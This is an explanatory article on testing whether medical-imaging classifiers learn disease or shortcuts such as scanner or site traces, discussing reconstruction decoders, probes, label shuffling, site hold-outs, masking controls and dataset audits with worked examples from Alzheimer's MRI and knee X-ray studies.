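# Testing whether a medical-imaging classifier has learned disease or a shortcut: reconstruction error and auxiliary tasks as evidence

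## What the check is meant to show

A medical-imaging classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a brain MRI or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs agree with doctors' diagnoses of a large set of example scans, without anyone specifying the signs of disease. A network can reach that agreement without learning anything about the disease. For example, if most of the sick patients in the set were scanned on one particular scanner, the network can rely on traces of that scanner in the image. A *shortcut* is a cue like this, which predicts the diagnosis in the available data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the diagnosis in other data.

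Scanner manufacturer is one of the documented medical shortcuts that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists, yet few researchers look for them. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither report nor test for shortcut learning. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language and in fact responded to the faces of its questioners.)

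One possible check is to try to rebuild the scan from the network's internal features, or to use them to predict other facts about the patient. Researchers take success as evidence that the features are biologically meaningful. How strong that evidence is depends on what they mean by "meaningful".

### From voxels to a diagnosis

The network receives a brain MRI as a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell is a voxel, the counterpart of a pixel, and its number gives the signal strength at one spot in the head or, after preprocessing, a value derived from that signal, such as the amount of gray matter there. *Latent space projections and atlases* (Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues, 2025) uses grids of 121 × 145 × 121, a little over 2.1 million voxels per scan.

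The classifier has two parts. An *encoder* turns the grid into a list of numbers called the *representation*, whose entries are the features, and a *classification head* turns the representation into a diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses linear heads, which compute a weighted sum of the features. Training changes the encoder and head together to reduce a single quantity, the classification loss, which is large when the predicted probabilities disagree with the labels.

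Two scores usually summarize the result. Accuracy is the share of scans that the classifier gets right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If 70 of every 100 people in a group are healthy, a program that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 70% but an AUC of 0.5. Both scores describe performance on one set of scans. Gorriz (2026) points out in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that accuracy is an empirical average and does not by itself quantify how the classifier will behave in future. Neither score shows which cue the classifier used.

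A *decoder* produces an approximate copy of the scan from the encoder's representation. An encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input form an *autoencoder*. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes the resulting representation as a compressed code that keeps the information needed to recover the input. In Gorriz and colleagues' network, the code has about 311,000 numbers, roughly a seventh of the voxel count. The *reconstruction error* measures how far the rebuilt scan is from the original. It is often the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average over all N voxels of the squared difference between the true and rebuilt values.

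MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An *auxiliary task* is anything the network is trained or tested on besides the diagnosis, such as rebuilding the scan or predicting the patient's age or the scanner. Training the network on an auxiliary task changes its encoder. A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that the researcher trains to predict some quantity from the frozen representation, so the encoder stays the same. The researcher then checks the probe's predictions on scans that were not used to train it.

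### Shortcuts and the faults they resemble

Suppose a data set holds 1,000 brain scans, half from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy people of similar age. A memory clinic with scanner A supplied 450 of the Alzheimer's scans and 50 of the healthy ones. A research center with scanner B supplied the rest. The rule "scanner A means Alzheimer's" labels 900 of the 1,000 scans correctly.

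The scans also contain an anatomical cue. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that memory depends on, tends to shrink in Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a rule based on its volume classifies 800 scans correctly. During training, using the scanner cue lowers the loss more than using hippocampal volume does. Combining the two lowers it further, so a model can rely partly on a shortcut. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the relevant feature.

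That survey also separates correlations that come from how the data was assembled, such as the link between scanner and diagnosis, from those that exist in the world at large, such as the link between old age and Alzheimer's disease. Whether a correlation of the second kind counts as spurious depends on the task. Age is a legitimate input to a tool that estimates risk, but a nuisance in one that is supposed to detect tissue damage.

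Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that a correlation in the data only gives a classifier an opportunity to learn a shortcut, and the classifier may ignore it. *Negative controls* can reveal such opportunities. A negative control is a test that the classifier should fail if it works as claimed, such as predicting shuffled labels or diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from scans with the brain blanked out.

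Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting, where the network has fitted peculiarities of the individual training scans. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new cases from the same source. A shortcut rule works on those new cases but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule works on all three. In the example, a researcher who sets aside 200 of the 1,000 scans at random will find the scanner rule about 90% accurate on them, because a random split preserves the link between scanner and diagnosis in the test set.

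Data leakage is a fault in the test itself. It occurs when information from the test scans reaches the development of the classifier, for instance because slices of one patient's scan are in both the training and test sets. Leakage inflates the score and can hide overfitting. Splitting the data by patient before cutting scans into slices fixes this problem, but it doesn't stop the classifier from using differences between scanners as a shortcut.

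A sign of disease can be real without being specific to one disease. General brain shrinkage accompanies Alzheimer's disease, but it is also the common end point of several other neurodegenerative diseases. Balthazar (2025), in *The relevance of magnetic resonance imaging in the era of Alzheimer's disease*, notes that the diagnostic criteria of 2018 and 2024 treat MRI findings as nonspecific for that reason. A classifier that depends on shrinkage may distinguish patients from healthy people in any hospital and still fail when people with other dementias are included. Hippocampal sclerosis of aging, which *Characterizing the MRI signature of hippocampal sclerosis of aging* estimates affects between 10 and 25% of people over 80, is also associated with a small hippocampus and is often mistaken for Alzheimer's disease. In this example, hippocampal shrinkage therefore represents only a cue that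 comes from the patient's brain, which need not be specific to Alzheimer's disease.

### Present, used, holds elsewhere

The statement that a classifier "has learned meaningful structure" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own kind of test: that the representation contains the relevant information, that the classification head uses it, or that the resulting rule holds in other hospitals.

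Reconstruction and probes test whether information is present in a representation. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a paper on drones whose definitions also apply to scans, distinguishes two kinds of presence. A representation *encodes* a quantity if the two have nonzero mutual information, meaning that they share any information at all. The quantity is *decodable* if some model from a stated family can recover it from the representation to within a stated error. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is encoded. For example, a representation might store only the square of the difference in volume between the left and right hippocampus. It would carry information about asymmetry, but no probe could recover from it which side is smaller. A probe can also fail because it is too simple or because there are too few scans for the effect to show. For this reason,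 *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a probe's success as good evidence that information is present, but its failure as poor evidence that the information is absent.

Use is a property of the classifier's behavior. For Su and Zhang, a classifier uses a quantity M if setting M to one value rather than another changes the distribution of its outputs:

P(diagnosis | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(diagnosis | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ and m₂

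The "do" means that someone sets the value rather than selecting scans that already have it. Selecting scans would mislead because even a perfect classifier would diagnose Alzheimer's disease in 90% of the scans from scanner A and 10% of those from scanner B, since those are the proportions of scans that come from patients with the disease. Comparing scans of the same person, taken on both machines within a few days, avoids this problem. If the diagnosis changes systematically with the machine, the classifier relies on differences between the scanners.

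A representation can contain information that the classifier does not use, as Su and Zhang prove with a simple construction. The representation consists of two independent numbers, and the classifier's head uses only the second. A probe can recover the first number exactly, even though changing it never alters the output. If the first number is hippocampal volume and the second is a trace of the scanner, the classifier passes an anatomy probe perfectly but diagnoses from the scanner. (The proof assumes the numbers are independent; in the example data they would be correlated.) The same holds if the two are swapped, so a probe that recovers the scanner does not show that the classifier relies on it. Phuntsho and colleagues call the presence of such information cue encoding and its use cue reliance.

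Testing whether a classifier uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the usual method as selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later steps change as expected. In imaging, researchers can rescan the patient, alter the model's representation directly, or make a *counterfactual image*, a scan edited so that one property changes and the rest stays the same. Keeping the rest the same is hard, because an edit that shrinks the hippocampus may also introduce artifacts.

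An *external test* checks whether the rule holds on data from hospitals, scanners or populations absent from training. In a third hospital that scans everyone on one machine, the scanner rule gives every patient the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5. But an external test does not establish which cue a classifier uses. A classifier that depends on the hippocampus can lose accuracy in a new hospital because the images there are blurrier, and one that depends on the scanner can keep its accuracy if the new hospital also sends its memory patients to a separate machine. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that a geographically separate group of patients may still share scanners, preprocessing or referral habits with the training data, and that a drop in performance does not identify the cue behind it.

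### The argument from reconstruction

Reconstruction is appealing as a check because of a known weakness in ordinary classifier training. The classification loss does not reward the network for encoding more of the image than it needs to separate the labels. Geirhos and colleagues describe decision rules that depend on a single predictive pixel and ignore everything else. A network that relies on one trace of the scanner could discard all information about the brain and classify just as well. A decoder working from that representation would produce a poor copy of the image. If the copy is good, the network has evidently kept information about the brain, which may be taken as evidence that it has learned the disease.

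Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Rebuilding a scan accurately requires a representation that encodes the anatomy in it.
2. A network that encodes anatomy will diagnose from anatomy.
3. So a low reconstruction error counts against a shortcut.

The first premise is reasonable, given a sensible standard for "accurately" and a decoder and classification head that work from the same representation. It concerns only whether information is present in that representation. Gorriz and colleagues use a version of it when they take a consistently low MSE on gray-matter maps, where degeneration is often most pronounced, as support for their encoder's ability to capture diagnostically relevant anatomy.

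The second premise is the one to test, because the argument relies on it to infer use from presence. In *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, Alberti, Seuret and colleagues (2017) question a similar idea, which they present as a common intuition, that features good for reconstruction will also give high classification accuracy. The premise may seem plausible partly because a radiologist who could draw a patient's brain from memory has presumably looked at the brain before giving a diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues caution against this inference from humanlike performance to a humanlike strategy.

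The second premise is false as a universal statement, because the two-number construction is a counterexample. It could still be true as a tendency of networks that people actually train, which is all the conclusion needs. Among classifiers with equal diagnostic accuracy, some may diagnose from the hippocampus and others from the scanner. A low reconstruction error is evidence against the shortcut only if the hippocampus group reaches it more often than the scanner group does. One reason to doubt this is that a faithful copy of a scan has to reproduce the scanner's traces along with the brain. If both groups reach low error equally often, a low error doesn't change the odds that a given classifier relies on the scanner.

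## Accurate classifiers that rely on the wrong cues, and the control runs that expose them

Reconstructing a scan from a classifier's features requires training a decoder, and an accurate reconstruction does not show which cue the classifier uses. Several simpler control runs can expose a shortcut without a decoder. They need only the classifier, its data and some retraining, but their results can be hard to interpret, as a recent experiment on Alzheimer's disease illustrates.

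### Alzheimer's disease from a black-and-white mask

Researchers often prepare brain MRI for a classifier by skull-stripping, which uses software to remove the skull, scalp and everything else outside the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that this step gives networks unintended cues and draws them away from more relevant signs of the disease.

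They took their scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research collection. The patient group had 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease, and the control group had 990 scans of 201 healthy people. The researchers matched the groups for age and sex, and the mean age was about 75 in both. They put 70% of the data in the training set and 15% each in the validation and test sets, keeping each person's scans in the same set.

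Software then warped every scan to fit a standard template brain and scaled its brightness to that of the white matter. The researchers kept a whole-head and a skull-stripped version of each scan. They also turned both into black-and-white masks at three brightness thresholds (13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the white-matter peak), making every voxel above the threshold white and the rest black. A mask keeps shapes but loses all shading, including the contrast between gray and white matter, which Alzheimer's disease also changes.

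For each of the eight versions, they trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten random splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. The mean test accuracies below have standard deviations of roughly 4 to 5.5 points, and chance is 50%.

| Input | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Full gray scale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Mask, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Mask, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
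| Mask, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on gray-scale scans by 10.5 points. Removing the shading from the stripped scans lowered accuracy by 3.5 points at the lowest threshold and by almost nothing at the highest. The researchers compared the classifiers on the same test scans and found a statistically significant difference in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons between a stripped mask and the stripped gray-scale scan.

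They also used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps, which estimate how much each voxel contributed to a decision. This method passes the classifier's output score backward through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer according to their contributions, until every voxel has a share. For the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance lay at the tissue boundary. The heatmaps of the stripped gray-scale classifier also resembled those of the stripped-mask classifiers (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) much more than those of the whole-head gray-scale classifier (0.13).

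Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on volume and shape, particularly on the brain contour that skull-stripping introduces. In an unprocessed scan, the brain borders fluid, membranes and bone. After skull-stripping, it borders uniform black, so its outline becomes one of the strongest edges in the image. The researchers call reliance on this edge a shortcut because preprocessing created the edge, and they compare the effect to an interviewer steering the answers.

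### Whether the contour is a shortcut

The contour poorly fits the earlier definition of a shortcut, which excludes signs of the disease. Software sharpened the edge, but the edge's position depends on the brain, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

The masks preserve much of that shrinkage. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that the masks capture enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain), a smaller hippocampus and the shape of the cerebellum. They chose the thresholds partly to preserve patterns of shrinkage, and they note that warping a brain to the template does not fully correct for it. A classifier that measured real shrinkage could therefore do well on the masks.

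Their answer to this objection is narrower than the paper's title. They argue that the networks depend on coarse volume instead of finer changes in the tissue, and that skull-stripping steers the networks toward "artificially introduced yet well-established features like volumetry". That is a reasonable complaint about a classifier meant to find something new in the tissue, but a weaker one about a classifier that only has to separate patients from healthy people, because general shrinkage is a real, if nonspecific, sign of disease. The introduction also lists structural atrophy among the markers that stripping might lead networks to overlook. The mask results cannot support that part of the hypothesis, because the masks still show atrophy.

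The network reached 78.0% accuracy on whole-head masks at the highest threshold, without skull-stripping. The contour explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because a network can get most of the accuracy without the artificial edge. Part of the 10.5-point gain from stripping may also come from tuning, since the researchers optimized the network's design on stripped gray-scale scans and used it unchanged for the other seven versions.

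Equal accuracy doesn't establish that two classifiers use the same cue. Each mask classifier is a new network trained without shading, so its 81.6% accuracy shows that shape is enough to reach that score. The gray-scale classifier could have reached the same score partly by other means. The heatmaps are correlated, but a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves room for differences. A heatmap also shows only where a cue is. We would expect relevance at the edge of the brain both from a network that measures shrinkage of the cortex and from one that responds to errors in the stripping software.

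The supplement has better evidence of a problem. Tinauer and colleagues tested the trained networks on scans from Graz, Austria. Accuracy on whole-head gray-scale images barely changed, from 71.1% on ADNI to 72.3% on the Graz scans. Accuracy on skull-stripped images fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, so the advantage of stripping shrank from 10.5 points to 0.6. Accuracy on the stripped masks at the two lower thresholds fell to 58.5% and 52.2%. After stripping, brain volumes in the Graz scans differed systematically from those in ADNI, and the researchers suggest that this difference may explain the losses.

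The offset can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy with the whole-head mask at the middle threshold fell from 72.7% to 51.9%, although the volumes of the whole-head versions were similar in the two places. In the Graz test, the healthy people came from a stroke prevention study and the patients from a dementia registry, so any difference between the two studies was also a difference between the diagnoses and could have raised or lowered accuracy. Still, the test shows that most of the extra accuracy from skull-stripping, whatever cue produced it, did not carry over to another hospital's data.

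### Beer and refried beans from a knee X-ray

It is hard to say how much of a brain's outline reflects disease. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Scientific Reports, December 2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling avoided that difficulty by choosing a target that the image should not reveal. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoids beer or refried beans.

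*Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites in a US osteoarthritis study. The labels came from what patients reported about their diets at enrollment. The networks, which used a standard, fairly small design called ResNet18, reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where chance is 0.5.

The researchers rule out luck and attribute the scores to shortcuts. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, which led the study, gives differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as examples. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Attempts to remove such cues had little success, because a network that could no longer use one would learn another that it had not used before.

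Some of the 0.73 may still come from the knee, since beer drinking varies with sex and body weight, and both affect a knee X-ray. Hill says the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, but those clues may still contribute. Either way, the result undermines the common inference that a model with such a score has found a sign of disease. A researcher who had obtained an AUC of 0.73 for a plausible target, such as future knee pain, might well have announced a new sign of disease. The beer result shows that a model can reach that score on these images without finding one.

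### Splitting the data by patient and by site

Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues concluded that researchers seldom report controls of this kind. Of the 173 papers in their review, they selected only 37 for detailed analysis as work on detecting or mitigating shortcuts. That proportion, about a fifth, doesn't estimate how often classifier studies test for shortcuts, because a review of this topic does not sample the whole field. The control runs described here are worth doing and publishing before any reconstruction test.

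The first step is to put all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set. The ADNI experiment had about six scans per patient and five per control. Suppose its researchers had instead assigned scans at random, with 70% going to training. For a test scan from a person with six scans, the chance that none of the other five was in the training set would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The training set would have included another scan of the same person for nearly every test scan, so a network could have scored well by recognizing individual brains.

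Researchers can check whether the network recognizes people by training the classifier twice, once with the data split by scan and once with it split by patient. A much higher score when one person's scans can appear in both training and test sets suggests that it does, and researchers should discard that score. The score from the patient-level split can still depend on cues that different patients share, such as their hospital.

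A classifier trained on ADNI scans could use the site as a cue. Tinauer and colleagues matched their groups by age and sex but not by site, and their supplement lists the sites of the 3,269 scans from which they drew the final 1,980. One site contributed 40 scans of patients and none of controls, and another contributed 80 scans of controls and none of patients. Suppose a rule uses only the site and the scanner's manufacturer, and labels a scan "Alzheimer's" if that combination supplies a larger share of all the patients' scans than of all the controls' scans. On the listed counts, this rule would classify about 70% of each group correctly, close to the whole-head classifier's 71.1%.

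That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same counts define and score the rule, and the final selection may have had a different mix of sites. The figure doesn't show that the networks read the site from the scans, but it does mean that a split by patient, with the same sites on both sides, cannot rule this out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 data sets, cites early evidence that networks can tell chest X-rays from different hospitals apart.

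To check, the researcher trains the network on all sites but one, or all but a small group, tests it on the held-out sites, and repeats this until every site has served as test data. Grouping is necessary where a site supplied only one diagnosis, since AUC needs both. The researcher should calculate AUC separately for each held-out group, so that differences between sites do not affect the ranking. A clear fall from the patient-level score is a cause for concern, as is wide variation between groups. Scores from small sites will vary by chance, so each score needs a confidence interval.

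A good result on a held-out site has two limits. First, different sites may share a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined classifiers trained on COVID-19 images from one source and COVID-19-negative images from another, and found that such shortcuts can persist even in external data. Second, holding out a site changes the classifier. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans from two scanners, training without scanner B leaves only scans from scanner A, so the network cannot learn the scanner rule and has to use something else. Success on scanner B would show that anatomy is sufficient for a diagnosis, but the classifier trained on both scanners could still rely on the scanner.

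### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels tests the evaluation procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the diagnoses among the patients, repeats every step that used the labels, retrains the network from scratch and scores it against the shuffled diagnoses. The AUC should scatter around 0.5. If its average over many shuffles is clearly higher, information about the test labels is reaching the training process. This can happen when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, or when a step before the split, such as choosing the most predictive voxels, used everyone's diagnosis.

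All scans of one patient must receive the same shuffled label. If each scan gets its own random label, recognizing the patient no longer helps the network predict the label, so the run won't reveal the leak that splitting by scan creates.

A single shuffle is not enough, because small test sets give erratic scores. For n₁ patients and n₂ controls with one scan each, the standard deviation of the AUC under pure chance is

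√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

With 24 patients and 30 controls, about 15% of the people in the ADNI experiment, the standard deviation of the AUC under chance is 0.08, so an AUC of 0.6 from one run with shuffled labels is unremarkable. A hundred or more shuffled runs show the range of AUCs that chance produces, and the AUC with the true labels should be higher than nearly all of them.

Passing this test is no evidence against a shortcut. Shuffling breaks the links between diagnosis and both scanner and anatomy, so a classifier that relies entirely on the scanner will also drop to 0.5. Shuffling the labels separately within each scanner is more informative. In the 1,000-scan example, scanner A would keep its 450 Alzheimer's labels and 50 healthy ones, but they would be randomly reassigned among the people scanned on it. A network could still reach 90% accuracy by identifying the scanner.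 If the classifier trained on the true labels does no better than 90%, its accuracy is no evidence that it has learned any anatomy. If it does better, it has probably learned something more, though it may still use the scanner.

### Removing the disease from the image or the label

Another control removes the part of the image where the disease should be visible. For Alzheimer's disease, the researcher covers the brain and retrains the classifier on what is left. The cover should be a box of the same size and position in every scan, because erasing exactly the brain would leave a hole that still shows its outline. If the AUC still exceeds the range from shuffled labels, something outside the brain predicts the diagnosis. This could be a trace of the scanner or the way the technician positioned the head. If the researcher has not balanced the groups by age and sex, it could also be either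 of those, since both affect the face and skull.

A high score from a silhouette alone is harder to interpret, as the ADNI masks show. It is worrying if the developers say their classifier detects changes inside the tissue, because a classifier can score well on the same data without doing so. They should expect a high score, however, if they say it detects shrinkage. The whole-head mask's 62.5% accuracy at the lowest threshold is more suspicious than its size suggests. Tinauer and colleagues found that the networks began to use regions such as the ventricles only from the middle threshold upward, so it is less clear what separated the groups in the lowest-threshold mask.

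These runs show whether the remaining pixels contain a cue, but the original classifier may not use it. They also miss any cue inside the region that the researcher treats as relevant. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, mentions a familiar example: chest drains used as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain as a treatment, and it lies in the same part of the X-ray as the disease. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on images with different regions masked. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from the AUC alone, but the AUC gave no such evidence in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. It also warns that a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

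In an implausible-target control, the researcher keeps the images, splits, network and training settings of the diagnostic run but replaces the diagnostic label with something the scan should not reveal, such as beer drinking in the study by Hill and colleagues. An AUC above the range obtained with shuffled labels suggests that the images contain cues to where, when or from whom they came, and that this network can learn them. It does not prove that the diagnostic classifier relies on the same cues.

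How much a reassuring result means depends on the target. Anatomy is unlikely to reveal whether a patient's record number is odd or even, but the number is normally unrelated to the scanner too, so a network could score 0.5 on it even if the diagnostic data contained a severe scanner shortcut. A better target varies between sites about as much as the diagnosis does and has no likely effect on the organ in the scan. Diet, insurance type or the day of the appointment may qualify, depending on the hospitals.

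### Auditing the data set

The controls so far involve training the diagnostic network or a variant of it, whereas an audit looks for risky attributes in the data before that network exists. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes one such method, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In its example, skin photographs come from a cancer clinic and a general clinic that use different cameras. Doctors at the cancer clinic often include a ruler in the picture to track a tumor's growth, so a network can learn to associate the ruler and the camera quality with cancer.

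Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe the method. It gives each recorded attribute, such as the site, the year or the patient's age, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y, with an adjustment for chance:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the 1,000-scan example, half the people have Alzheimer's disease, so the uncertainty about a diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing the scanner reduces it to 0.47 bits, which gives the scanner a utility of 0.53 before adjustment. The rule based on hippocampal volume, which is 80% accurate and is wrong equally often in both groups, has a utility of 0.28.

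Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researcher trains a separate network to do this, tests it on held-out scans, and computes the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. When the disease affects the image, as Alzheimer's does in a brain scan, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor on the scans from each diagnosis. Otherwise a predictor could recognize Alzheimer's and infer scanner A from that, without detecting any trace of the scanner itself.

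The researchers applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labeled benign or malignant. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of the image and its original height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin color was moderately detectable, at 0.42, and had no utility. The height and width results are surprising because the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the test. The original dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image, and traces of that source survive resizing.

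To test how much a cue with a utility of only 0.05 could harm a classifier, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, perfectly detectable mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the diagnosis. They then trained classifiers and tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real cue is rarely so easy to detect and rarely reverses completely in a new hospital. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used results from hundreds of trained models to show that such screening reliably identifies nearly imperceptible artifacts.

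An attribute that scores high on both measures should prompt a closer look, but there is no universal threshold because the values are not easily comparable between data sets. The audit also can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease. Hippocampal volume, a real sign of disease, would score high on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge each attribute. The audit can test only recorded attributes, so low scores don't rule out a shortcut based on something the hospitals didn't record, such as which technician positioned the patients or which version of the skull-stripping software was used.

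## Adding a reconstruction task to a classifier

The controls and audits described so far can show which cues in the data a network could use, but not how much of the scan a particular classifier's representation retains. A decoder, which reconstructs the scan from that representation, can show some of this. Researchers train the decoder together with the classifier, train it first and build the classifier on top, or attach it to a finished classifier. The reconstructions from these three approaches may look alike, but they are evidence about different things.

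### Where the decoder goes

In *joint training*, the classification head and the decoder work from the same representation, and training reduces a single sum. Gille, Guyard and Barlaud (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Using a Supervised Autoencoder for Biomedical Applications*, write it as

loss = classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The researcher chooses λ (lambda), the weight on the reconstruction loss. At each training step, the classification loss updates the head, the reconstruction loss updates the decoder, and both update the encoder.

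With a *pretrained autoencoder*, the researcher first trains an encoder and decoder to copy scans without using diagnoses, then freezes the encoder and trains a head on its representation.

To build a *post-hoc decoder*, the researcher freezes a trained classifier and trains a new decoder to rebuild each scan from the features the classifier's encoder produces. The test scans should come from patients whose scans were not used to train either the classifier or the decoder.

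Only a post-hoc decoder examines an existing classifier without changing it. Suppose a hospital has a classifier trained on diagnoses alone and wants to know whether its representation retains the shape of the hippocampus. Retraining with a reconstruction loss (λ = 0.1) would produce a second classifier with a different encoder. That encoder might retain that shape only because the reconstruction loss rewarded it, even if the original encoder had discarded it. The second classifier's reconstructions are therefore not evidence about the first. Joint training can instead test whether adding the reconstruction task improves the classifier.

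A pretrained autoencoder's reconstructions show what information was available to the classification head. The encoder was trained without diagnoses, so it can't have learned that scanner A goes with Alzheimer's disease. But it may well have kept traces of the scanner, and the head, which is trained on diagnoses, can learn to use them.

A good reconstruction from a post-hoc decoder shows that the trained classifier's representation contains information about the anatomy. This is not very surprising, because the intermediate layers of classifiers trained on ordinary photographs preserve nearly everything except some local detail. A poor reconstruction, like a failed probe, is much weaker evidence that the information is absent.

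Two technical mistakes can spoil the comparison. The first is setting λ to zero in joint-training code to get a post-hoc decoder, which leaves the decoder untrained. The researcher has to train the decoder on the reconstruction loss while preventing that loss from updating the encoder. The second is leaving the encoder in training mode, because some layers keep running averages that change whenever scans pass through, even if the weights are frozen. The researcher can detect such changes by checking that the classifier gives identical outputs for a few scans before and after the decoder is trained.

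### The size and shape of the bottleneck

The representation is also called the bottleneck, because all the information the decoder receives about a scan passes through it. Malé, Fortea and colleagues (2026) varied its size in *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis*. They trained autoencoders on 1,693 brain scans from two public collections, the Human Connectome Project and IXI, then trained classifiers on the representations of scans from a hospital in Barcelona. One task used scans of people with Down syndrome, who often develop Alzheimer's disease. The classifiers had to separate 218 people with no signs of Alzheimer's from 144 with early or established Alzheimer's.

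Each scan had about 7.1 million voxels. The bottleneck was a small three-dimensional grid with three numbers in each cell.

| Bottleneck grid | Numbers per scan | MSE on Down syndrome scans | Alzheimer's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 × 24 | 41,472 | 0.001 | 82.9% | 0.903 |
| 12 × 12 × 12 | 5,184 | 0.005 | 83.2% | 0.895 |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 81 | 0.009 | 83.4% | 0.895 |

The reconstruction error rose about ninefold, but the classification accuracy hardly changed. (Answering "no Alzheimer's" every time would have been 60% accurate.) The classifiers used information that remained after compression to 81 numbers, so they needed little of the detail required for a faithful copy. That information could have been enlarged ventricles or general signs of age, since Alzheimer's becomes much more common as people with Down syndrome grow older.

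Malé and colleagues' own plot of their largest representation is evidence against their claim that the features are purely neuroanatomical and free from confounding influences, which they base on the encoder having received only brain scans. In the plot, scans from the Human Connectome Project form a cluster apart from other healthy people's scans, and the researchers suggest differences in acquisition, demographics or scanners as the reason. Their external test doesn't show whether the features are free from confounding. The classifiers that separate people with and without Down syndrome labelled 63 scans from another study with at least 99% accuracy, but all 63 people had Down syndrome, so a classifier that labelled every unfamiliar scan as Down syndrome would have scored 100%.

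In joint training and pretraining, the researcher chooses the size of the bottleneck. If it is as large as the scan, the network can pass the voxels straight through. With a post-hoc decoder, the classifier's design already fixes the size, and the main choice is where to attach the decoder. Many classifiers end with a grid of features, average each feature over all positions, and pass only the averages to the head. A decoder attached before the averaging will usually make a sharper copy of the scan because it can use the position of each feature, but the head never receives those positions. To learn what information the head receives, the researcher should attach the decoder after the averaging and accept a blurrier copy.

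Skip connections cause a similar problem. These direct links from early encoder layers to late decoder layers are standard in the U-Net, a common network for medical images. They let detail bypass the bottleneck, so a sharp reconstruction is weak evidence of what the bottleneck contains. A decoder meant to test a representation should not have skip connections.

### Choosing λ

A value of λ can be interpreted only if the units of the two losses are known. For a two-class problem with balanced groups, the usual classification loss starts at about 0.69. Suppose voxel values run from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.003. With λ = 1, reconstruction makes up about 0.4% of the total loss. If the program sums the squared errors over 2.1 million voxels instead of averaging them, the same λ makes the reconstruction loss about 9,000 times larger than the classification loss. The size of a loss is also only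 a rough guide to how much it changes the encoder's weights. A better starting point is the λ at which both losses would change those weights by similar amounts.

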